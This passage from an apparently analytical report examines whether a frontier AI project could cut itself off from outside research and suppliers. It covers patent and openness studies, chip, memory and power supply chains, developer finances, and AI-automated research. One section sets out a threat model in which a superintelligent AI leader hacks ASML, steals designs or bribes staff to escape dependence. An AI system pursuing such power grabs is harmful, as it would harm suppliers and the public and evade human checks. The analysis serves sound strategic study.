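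Patents can also make materials hard to obtain. In the 1990s DuPont controlled the rights to a mouse bred to develop cancer and to a method of switching off a mouse's genes in chosen tissues. It restricted how scientists could share the mice and wanted a stake in their discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made the mice much easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared papers about these mice with papers about engineered mice that the agreements did not cover, and found that research building on the newly available mice increased significantly.

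The company Celera sequenced the human genome in competition with a public project and sold access to its data, while the public project published its sequences for anyone to use. By 2003 the public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes, so Celera's restriction lasted at most about two years. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared Celera's genes with genes that the public project had sequenced at about the same time. She found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on Celera's genes. The gap persisted after the data became free, apparently because scientists had started working on other genes and stayed with them.

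In 1956 the telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, for free. Anyone could already read the patents, so the settlement gave other companies the right to use Bell's inventions rather than the knowledge of how they worked. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), Martin Watzinger and three colleagues compared Bell's patents with similar ones owned by others. Other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 percent over five years. Citations did not increase in telecommunications equipment, because Bell still controlled the market and competitors had nobody to sell to.

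Even a lower price can lead scientists to use existing research more. During the Second World War, the American government let publishers reprint German science books without the copyright owners' permission. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser (2021) compared these books with Swiss ones, which American publishers could not reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Citations to the German books rose sharply. Where the price fell by 10 percent more, citations rose by roughly 40 percent more. Researchers near libraries that had acquired the cheaper books accounted for much of the increase.

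These percentages describe particular mice, genes, patents or books, not science as a whole. Some researchers who took up a newly available mouse would otherwise have studied a different one, so total research probably rose by less. A citation also shows only that later work was related, not that it was valuable.

### Why newcomers matter

In several of these cases, much of the new work came from people who had not used the knowledge before. Opening access to the mice attracted new researchers, who pursued more varied lines of research. Young and small companies accounted for most of the extra inventions based on Bell's patents, and the cheaper German books reached libraries that could not have afforded the originals.

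Newcomers help because nobody knows in advance which use of a discovery will succeed. Suppose each approach has a 10 percent chance. One team trying one approach will succeed 10 percent of the time. If ten teams try ten unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If one researcher has about a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, ten researchers who all try the same approach still have a chance near 10 percent. Adding researchers who think alike therefore helps much less than adding researchers with different ideas. The owner of a discovery can hire more people, but may not know which outsiders would have had the useful idea.

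But more varied topics do not make up for losing contact with other scientists. After 1914, Allied and German scientists chose increasingly different topics, judging by the titles of their papers, yet those who had relied on each other's work produced less. The mouse researchers, by contrast, could try new directions and still read about everyone else's results.

### Exclusive rights and the first discovery

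The usual argument for exclusive rights is that some discoveries would never happen without them, because research often costs a lot and earns nothing until someone turns it into a product. In his lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016), the economist Philippe Aghion calls this the appropriability view. On this view, Celera's restrictions may have been worthwhile even though they reduced later research. Celera hoped to earn money from the genome, and its competition pushed the public project to work faster. If Celera made a gene available two years early, the limited research on it during those two years was better than none.

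The experiments provide little evidence on whether openness discourages invention, because most of them opened up things that already existed. Bell had made its inventions before the settlement, so the benefits of licensing them do not show how much a company would invent if it expected to give everything away. The mouse agreements are more informative. *Of Mice and Academics* reports that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the change. An early draft, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), argues that openness can even encourage basic research by leading to new lines of inquiry. But academics usually rely on grants and earn a reputation when others use their work, so a company that depends on sales may respond differently.

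Patents do not always hold back later research. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?*, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. To make the comparison fairer, they also used differences in how often patent examiners approve applications. Gene patents had no important effect on later research or products. But Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman (2015) found that when courts struck down patents, citations to those inventions rose by about 50 percent on average. The increase was mainly in fields such as computers and medical instruments, and came mostly from small companies building on inventions that large ones had owned.

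The gene results can be reconciled because patents and Celera restricted different things. A patent application describes the invention whether or not the office approves it, so scientists could read about all the genes that Sampat and Williams compared. Celera made companies negotiate for the data itself. Finding no effect from gene patents therefore doesn't show that secrecy is harmless, since a secretive project withholds both the description and the right to use it.

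### What a secretive project would lose

A project that keeps its discoveries secret but reads everyone else's would avoid most of the loss that scientists suffered after 1914, because the biochemists fell behind when they could no longer learn from others. An isolated project risks the same loss, and so does a secretive one if its competitors stop publishing in response.

Gross's patent evidence is closer to a secretive project's situation. Longer secrecy made other inventors less likely to build on a patent, but it did not make the owner less likely to do so, since the owner still knew what it had invented. Some owners lost sales and moved to other fields, but a secretive project would have an easier time because it could choose which discoveries to withhold, use them in its own products and change its mind later.

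The project would still lose the research that outsiders would have built on its work. Suppose it makes 10 discoveries a year and everyone else makes and publishes 100. If the project published too, everyone could use 110. Now suppose a tenth of the outside discoveries would have built on the project's, and secrecy prevents a quarter of those, similar to Williams's estimate for Celera. Outsiders then make 97.5 discoveries.

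| Share of outside research that would build on the project's | Discoveries the project can use | Discoveries everyone else can use | Project's loss from secrecy | Everyone else's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 100 | 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 107.5 | 97.5 | 2% | 11% |
| 50% | 97.5 | 87.5 | 11% | 20% |

In every row, secrecy reduces outsiders' discoveries more than the project's, so a project that cares mainly about its lead might choose it. But the project always ends up with exactly 10 more discoveries than everyone else. Both sides miss out on the research that outsiders never do, so its absence slows the project without extending its lead. The more useful the project's findings would have been to others, the more of its own progress it gives up for the same lead.

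## What frontier AI developers must obtain from others

A secretive AI project can read outsiders' papers for free, but it has to buy its chips, machines and most of its electricity from outsiders. A one-gigawatt training cluster uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. If each accelerator, a chip specialized for AI calculations, needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking, the cluster holds around 500,000 accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator joins two large processors to eight stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Filling the cluster would therefore take about a million processors and four million memory stacks, and no frontier AI developer manufactures either.

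### From the accelerator back to the lithography machine

Developers have some choice of accelerator. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs widely, while Google and Amazon design their own and mostly rent them out. Anthropic uses chips from all four and buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Nearly all of these designs go to one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that every leading AI chip still goes through its factories. That may be slightly exaggerated, since CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that large American AI customers have also chosen one of Samsung's processes. Intel is the only other company outside China that makes comparably advanced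 chips.

TSMC can't keep up with demand. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that the company's best processes were in short supply and that Nvidia and Apple dominated the capacity. TSMC budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for plants and equipment in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*). It announced another factory in October, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said customers were still raising their orders and that he couldn't tell whether the shortage would get better or worse (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

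TSMC itself depends on ASML for the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on chips. ASML is the only company that sells them, as International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) notes. ASML plans to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML's plans imply about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028, which the company expects to be too few. In the third quarter it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, about €240 million each.

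Even ASML could not work alone. It buys from about 5,000 suppliers, including two German companies that it can't easily replace. Zeiss makes the mirrors for its EUV machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers that produce the light.

### Memory, packaging and networks

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators. Samsung has sold all of its newest type of this memory for 2027 and expects shortages to last into 2028, CNews reports. SK Hynix says it has sold out through 2029 and has signed contracts, usually for five years, with 14 large customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026).

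Ganglani (2026) notes in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix's long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The other capacity it has "sold" is presumably covered by looser promises. 鲍 (2026) reports in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份* that buyers typically get 60 to 70 percent of the memory they wanted, and some pay deposits to secure it.

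Another factory must then mount the processors and memory close together in one package. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports that the research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end data center accelerators to ship worldwide in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them. ASE, Amkor and Intel offer alternatives. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that TSMC aims to roughly double its packaging capacity in 2027, but that new equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC normally bargains hard with equipment makers, but in 2026 it reportedly accepted their existing prices to get its machines on time.

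Developers have more choice in networking suppliers. Nvidia and Broadcom lead in the chips that connect accelerators, Marvell and Cisco are among the alternatives, and Chinese companies make many of the optical parts. But TSMC also makes the most advanced networking chips, so switching suppliers doesn't remove the dependence on TSMC.

### Electricity

A developer that can't get enough power from the grid can build its own gas plant, but three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GE Vernova was already taking reservations for 2031. The company expects to have contracts for at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026). The same article reports that grids in parts of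 the United States are reaching their limits and that some places have halted new data centers.

Data center operators make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 customers for gas equipment, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). They compete with ordinary power companies for turbines, whose average price per kilowatt should be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. Solar panels and batteries can arrive sooner, but China makes most of both.

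### How much of the gain suppliers keep

The shortages have been very profitable for some suppliers. The margins below come from unaudited results for the third quarter of 2026.

| Input | Main suppliers | Wait for more | Operating profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | Until 2027 or 2028 for new factories | 59% (TSMC) |
| EUV machines | ASML | Already taking orders for 2028 | 44% |
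| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Until 2030 at SK Hynix | 80% (SK Hynix) |
| Gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy | Until about 2031 | 15%, before depreciation (GE Vernova) |

Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was about 9 percent of its revenue. So far, the companies that supply AI developers have earned far more from the boom than Anthropic has, which supports Davidson's view that a leader might have to share its gains. But bargaining power changes with the market. SK Hynix made a large operating loss in 2023, when memory was plentiful. ASML has a monopoly and still earns a smaller margin than SK Hynix, which has two strong competitors, so a shortage can matter more than the number of suppliers. ASML has negotiated higher prices for new machines, and most of those increases will take effect from 2028.

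### Data, staff and capital

Training text can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A project that cut itself off could keep the text it had already collected, but it would get no new outside text and learn little from customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers would be training on roughly all the public text people have written. After that, any project, isolated or not, would need other kinds of data, such as programs that a computer can test automatically.

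Skilled people are also hard to replace quickly. Although a developer can hire a competitor's researcher within months, a country needs many years to educate a new one. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States.

Investors can withdraw much faster than that. By late October 2026, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared AI spending would slow. Developers also rely on a few companies for several things at once. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. They and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

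### How long a developer could go without selling

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Companies don't normally have half-year figures like these fully audited. OpenAI has no comparable public accounts because it filed its papers confidentially.

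Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If it stopped selling, it would save the cost of serving customers, plus roughly $3 billion every six months in marketing and fees to the companies that resell its models. Its remaining costs would be about $23 billion a year, so the money would last between five and six years. This is close to Kokotajlo's guess that investors could support a leading project for about five years.

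But that calculation assumes spending stays at its early 2026 level, and Anthropic has already ordered far more. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, and that its chip contracts total roughly $800 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives $441 billion, evidently counting the commitments differently. At $103 billion a year, the cash would last about 15 months. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

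If Anthropic stopped selling, it would have to break its contracts or find new investors. It also could not afford to replace its suppliers, because its cash would cover only about two years of TSMC's spending on plants and equipment.

A large technology company could go longer without selling its AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $400 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2025, mostly from the profits of older businesses. Google could keep its best AI to itself and still pay for chips out of its advertising revenue. Christiano's argument that hoarders run out of money is weaker for such a company, although the company would still grow more slowly than if it sold its AI.

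### Chips and power plants of their own

Google and Amazon save money and depend less on Nvidia by designing their own accelerators. But Google works with Broadcom and MediaTek on its chips, and DIGITIMES expects those two companies to need TSMC to package 393,000 wafers in 2027. Amazon has also been taking more of TSMC's advanced capacity. Amazon plans to have Intel package some of its chips in 2027, and Google plans to do the same in 2028. This would give them a second packaging supplier, but they would still depend on other companies.

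Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the project's capacity, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run any factory it used. TSMC's experience of running chip factories is harder to buy than the buildings and machines.

Buyers still depend on a machine's maker after they own it. Service contracts make up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion in outstanding orders, and ASML earns more than a quarter of its revenue from maintaining and upgrading machines it has already sold. A developer with its own gas plant also has to keep buying gas.

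### China's attempt to make its own AI chips

China is the closest test of how quickly a large economy could replace these suppliers. Its government was already subsidizing chipmakers when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC manufactures them. Because SMIC can't buy EUV machines, it has to expose each wafer several times with older ones, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Neither company publishes what this costs per working chip.

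Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. Even if Huawei succeeds, those 600,000 chips would equal only about 2 percent of the accelerators that DIGITIMES expects worldwide in 2027.

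Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. In 2025 Huawei linked 384 of them into a system with about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each Huawei chip therefore had about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The system also used around four times as much electricity, which China can supply more easily than most countries because it has been adding power stations so quickly.

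Some of these chips also contained foreign parts. When the analysis firm TechInsights took several apart in 2025, it found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. ASML still expects to earn about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, or roughly €9 billion, by selling China equipment that the export controls allow. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but that it had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

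Export controls have probably slowed China's supply of AI computing power while speeding up its efforts to replace foreign suppliers. Without the controls, Chinese developers would have bought more Nvidia chips, leaving Huawei with fewer customers to learn from. Napoleon's blockade helped French cotton spinners in a similar way. China may be progressing faster in memory. In October 2026 CXMT, its leading maker of ordinary memory, said it was adopting a new chip design. Asian memory shares fell sharply on the news, though investors' fears are weak evidence of what CXMT can produce.

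Chinese AI models have stayed within months of the best American ones despite the shortage of chips. But Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips that they bought before the export controls, smuggled in or rented abroad, so their progress doesn't show that a developer can do without foreign hardware. China's computer industry has far more customers and foreign contacts than the Soviet one had, and it still needs foreign machines.

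### Whether ASML could hold out against an AI leader

Davidson and Kokotajlo used ASML to test how much power a supplier would have over a company with superintelligent AI. Davidson imagined the company's AIs working with ASML's engineers to build much better lithography machines. He thought ASML could hold out for much of the profit by waiting six months for one of the AI company's competitors, and could help that competitor catch up if the AI company tried to replace ASML.

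Kokotajlo thought the AI company would find a way around this. Besides buying ASML or hiring away its suppliers, the company could hack ASML's computers and steal its designs, or bribe its employees to leave and its directors to cooperate. He considered ASML about as close to a monopoly as any supplier gets. He argued that makers of robots and raw materials have more competitors and would struggle to hold out together. Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for the AI company.

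Buying ASML at 20 times its recent annual profit would cost about $400 billion, three times the cash Anthropic has. If investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion or more, as reports suggest they may, it could pay with its own shares instead. But the Dutch government could block the sale, and ASML's customers would lobby hard against it.

Stolen designs would help less than their contents suggest. The Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers had its manuals and still took as long as IBM had, and the Chinese team has people who worked at ASML. These were human engineers, though, and a superintelligent AI might work out much of what the documents omit. It would still need physical parts, including mirrors, which it would have to get from Zeiss or make in a new factory.

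ASML would lose little by waiting at present, because it already has more orders than it can fill. Refusing to cooperate would not cut off the leader's chips right away, though, since TSMC and others would keep using the machines they have. ASML's strongest immediate threat might be to stop servicing those machines, but that would hurt all its customers.

### Dependence over months and over decades

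Over a few months, a project depends most on the companies that run its data centers and supply its electricity, because they could shut it down at once. A delay in new lithography machines would hardly affect it in that time, and the chips it already owns would keep working for years. If everyone else's computing power doubles every year, the relative size of a project with a fixed stock of chips falls to 71 percent of its starting level after six months and to 3 percent after five years. A project could therefore keep a short research lead even if it lost access to new chips.

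A short lead may not leave enough time to build factories and robots. At current delivery times, packaging equipment ordered on the first day of a six-month lead would arrive after the lead had ended. Davidson's scenario, in which physical capital doubles every few weeks, requires AI to shorten these times enormously or to find designs that don't need the scarce parts. A gradual break with the rest of the world, which Forethought considers especially plausible, would give the leader more time to prepare.

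Over decades, newcomers can replace almost any supplier. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the technology in 2018 and 2019. A second company might need less time because it would know that the technology works. TSMC, founded in 1987, took about 30 years to overtake Intel in manufacturing, and it did so with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States and revenue from customers all over the world.

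## Whether AI researchers could replace the outside world's research

A new chip factory takes years to build, but a project that already has chips can use them to run AI researchers, which it can copy almost instantly. If the AI researchers were good enough, the project would have its own scientific community and would lose much less by cutting itself off from the rest of the world's. Closed countries and wartime laboratories didn't have this option because they had to recruit and train people.

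### The growth equation with AI researchers

In Jones's equation, g = a · S^b · A^(−c), more researchers (S) speed up technology, while c measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If Z is the amount of computing power and k a constant, then S = kZA, and

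g = a · (kZA)^b · A^(−c) = a · (kZ)^b · A^(b − c)

With a fixed stock of chips, only the last factor changes. If b is larger than c, each software improvement raises the growth rate. If b is smaller, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Each doubling of A takes 2^(c − b) times as long as the one before.

Economists can estimate the ratio b/c without knowing b or c. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading developers becomes about 2.4 times as large. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors, 0.92 by 0.86, gives a ratio of 1.07. The table compares this with earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected. The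 last column assumes b is 1.

| What the estimate covers | b/c | Range | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software, several measures combined | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 96% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 72% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 87% |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 89% |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 115% |

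All of these are far above the value of about a third for the whole American economy, at which each doubling would take four times as long as the last. But most of the ranges include 1, so we can't tell from the data whether progress would speed up or slow down. If the first doubling takes three months, the first five doublings would take about 14 months at Tadepalli's central estimate, 8 months at the top of the range and nearly 13 years at the bottom. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident of acceleration, with a range of 1 to 4.

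Much of the uncertainty comes from estimates of software progress, which differ more than tenfold. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale. One study that Tadepalli uses accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. If only that factor counted, b/c would be about 0.1, and a project with a fixed stock of chips would soon stall. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they expected more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they might have looked for other methods.

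The equation also assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli's model drops that assumption and adds another condition. The share of research tasks AI can do must grow fast enough that the remaining human work does not hold up the rest. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of a runaway acceleration, because the inputs are too uncertain.

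### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily staff and computing power can replace each other. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they checked how much the companies shifted from staff to computing power as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

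Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted experiments. When they counted total computing power, thinking and computing could easily substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 2.58. When they counted near-full-size experiments, which take more computing power as leading models grow, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra thinking could not make up for missing experiments.

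Suppose a project gets a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, and that thinking and experiments start out equally important. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero. With zero elasticity, software progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

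Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. That helps if researchers can learn enough from small models. If they have to test ideas on models near the frontier, better algorithms may not help, because developers also use them to build more powerful models, and experiments on those models are as expensive as before.

Whitfill and Wu's data are weak because the pair had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A later estimate by Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggests that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Tadepalli's calculation leaves out experiments, so the true ratio of b to c could be lower than 1.07 if the need to run them slows progress.

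### How much research AI already does

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As Tadepalli explains, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Because the figure is weighted by staff time, Claude's share of the important discoveries may be much higher or lower than 26 percent.

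OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Jungco's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but that figure measures how long the agents worked, not what they achieved.

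Independent tests have given more modest results. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study of four attempts at autonomous research, in which AI systems showed weaknesses in both choosing and carrying out studies. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in a trial with experienced programmers that early-2025 AI tools made tasks take 19 percent longer. When some of the same programmers returned for a later trial, they were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, though the result was consistent with no gain. METR thinks the true gain may be larger, because people who relied heavily on AI tended to keep their tasks out of the trial.

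Speeding up researchers speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. If AI made half the work instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the new constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude, and the company estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, with a guess that a fivefold speedup of researchers would be enough.

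In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its results in November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration, mostly through helping human researchers rather than replacing them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused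 the acceleration.

The estimate depends on the models and tests included. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on.

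Even if the pace has doubled, the acceleration may not be able to sustain itself. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing during this period, whereas the condition that b exceeds c applies to a project with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback separately, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. They calculated that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

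The paper's best estimate is that each point raises productivity by about 9 percent. This spreads the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, 6.5 points raise research effort only about 1.8-fold, so each round of progress would be smaller than the last. In the paper's view, the fourfold gain is probably too high, but the benefit per point is rising.

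By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain from an unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain would just reach the threshold. But the newer model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the gain per point. METR also considers such informal polls very weak evidence. So the available figures suggest the feedback is getting stronger but don't establish that it can sustain itself.

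### Where the important ideas came from

Whether a project could do without outside research also depends on how much it uses now. The largest known improvement in language models came from the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. It accounts for most of the 6,930-fold gain mentioned earlier. OpenAI used it for its first GPT model the next year, and Anthropic has had access to it since its founding in 2021.

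Smaller advances came from many places. Researchers at the universities of Amsterdam and Toronto published Adam, a widely used training method, in 2014. In 2022 DeepMind published a better way to balance a model's size against its training data, and a group led from Stanford published FlashAttention, which makes transformers run faster on existing chips. A company that had stopped reading outside research in 2016 would have had to discover both 2022 advances itself. But these examples may exaggerate how much comes from outside, because nobody can count the discoveries that companies have kept secret.

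Companies now publish less about their best models. OpenAI left the model's size, design and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave similar reasons for the cuts to METR's report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that an account of what had caused the speedup was commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still publish many of their methods.

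As rivals publish less, a leading developer loses less by cutting itself off from them. Yet secrecy hadn't produced a large lead among public models by March 2026. In ratings that Stanford HAI (2026) reports, Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by 79 points, so people comparing the two models' answers would prefer Anthropic's about 61 percent of the time. Companies may be keeping up by copying each other or by making the same discoveries separately. A lead among unreleased models wouldn't appear in these ratings.

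If a developer gets half of its progress from outside and then cuts itself off, its own research has to become twice as productive just to maintain its earlier pace. If it gets 80 percent from outside, its research has to become five times as productive. The doubling that METR estimates would therefore roughly offset the loss in the first case, but it would not put the developer ahead. The rest of the world would also have AI researchers, unless the developer had kept its best models to itself.

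### Variety among copies

A million copies of one AI researcher may contribute much less than a million different people, because they are likely to think alike. Tadepalli notes that standard models of research assume that enough weak researchers can always match an exceptional one, but finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could replace a leading AI scientist. The same doubt applies to copies of a mediocre AI.

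There is some direct evidence that AI models repeat research ideas. In a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with ideas from human researchers. But when they had a model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. The model was from 2024, and newer ones may repeat ideas less often.

The estimates of b/c come from human researchers, who differ from one another. If copies of an AI researcher duplicate more of each other's work than humans do, b falls while c stays the same. Lowering b by a tenth would reduce Tadepalli's central estimate of b/c from 1.07 to 0.96, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

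Copies also have advantages over people. They can share a result immediately, keep complete records and work on whatever the project needs. The project can give them different instructions and information, or train several different models, although each extra model uses chips that could have run experiments. But some research has to happen in sequence, so if the next idea depends on the result of a two-month training run, even a million copies have to wait for it.

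An isolated project would also lose other groups' judgment about which problems matter. Anthropic has compared its models with its own researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. This self-reported result suggests AI is getting better at choosing useful next steps, but choosing the next step in someone else's project is easier than starting a new field.

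### Software progress and the physical economy

For a few months, improving AI software may require little beyond the chips, electricity and data a project already has. A project could therefore become almost self-sufficient in this research long before it could make its own chips. But better software doesn't by itself produce steel, medicines or robots.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, from the broader abilities that raise economic output. AI learns fastest from tasks whose answers a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics. A project might improve rapidly in these areas without becoming much better at running a factory. Some of the gains would also run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

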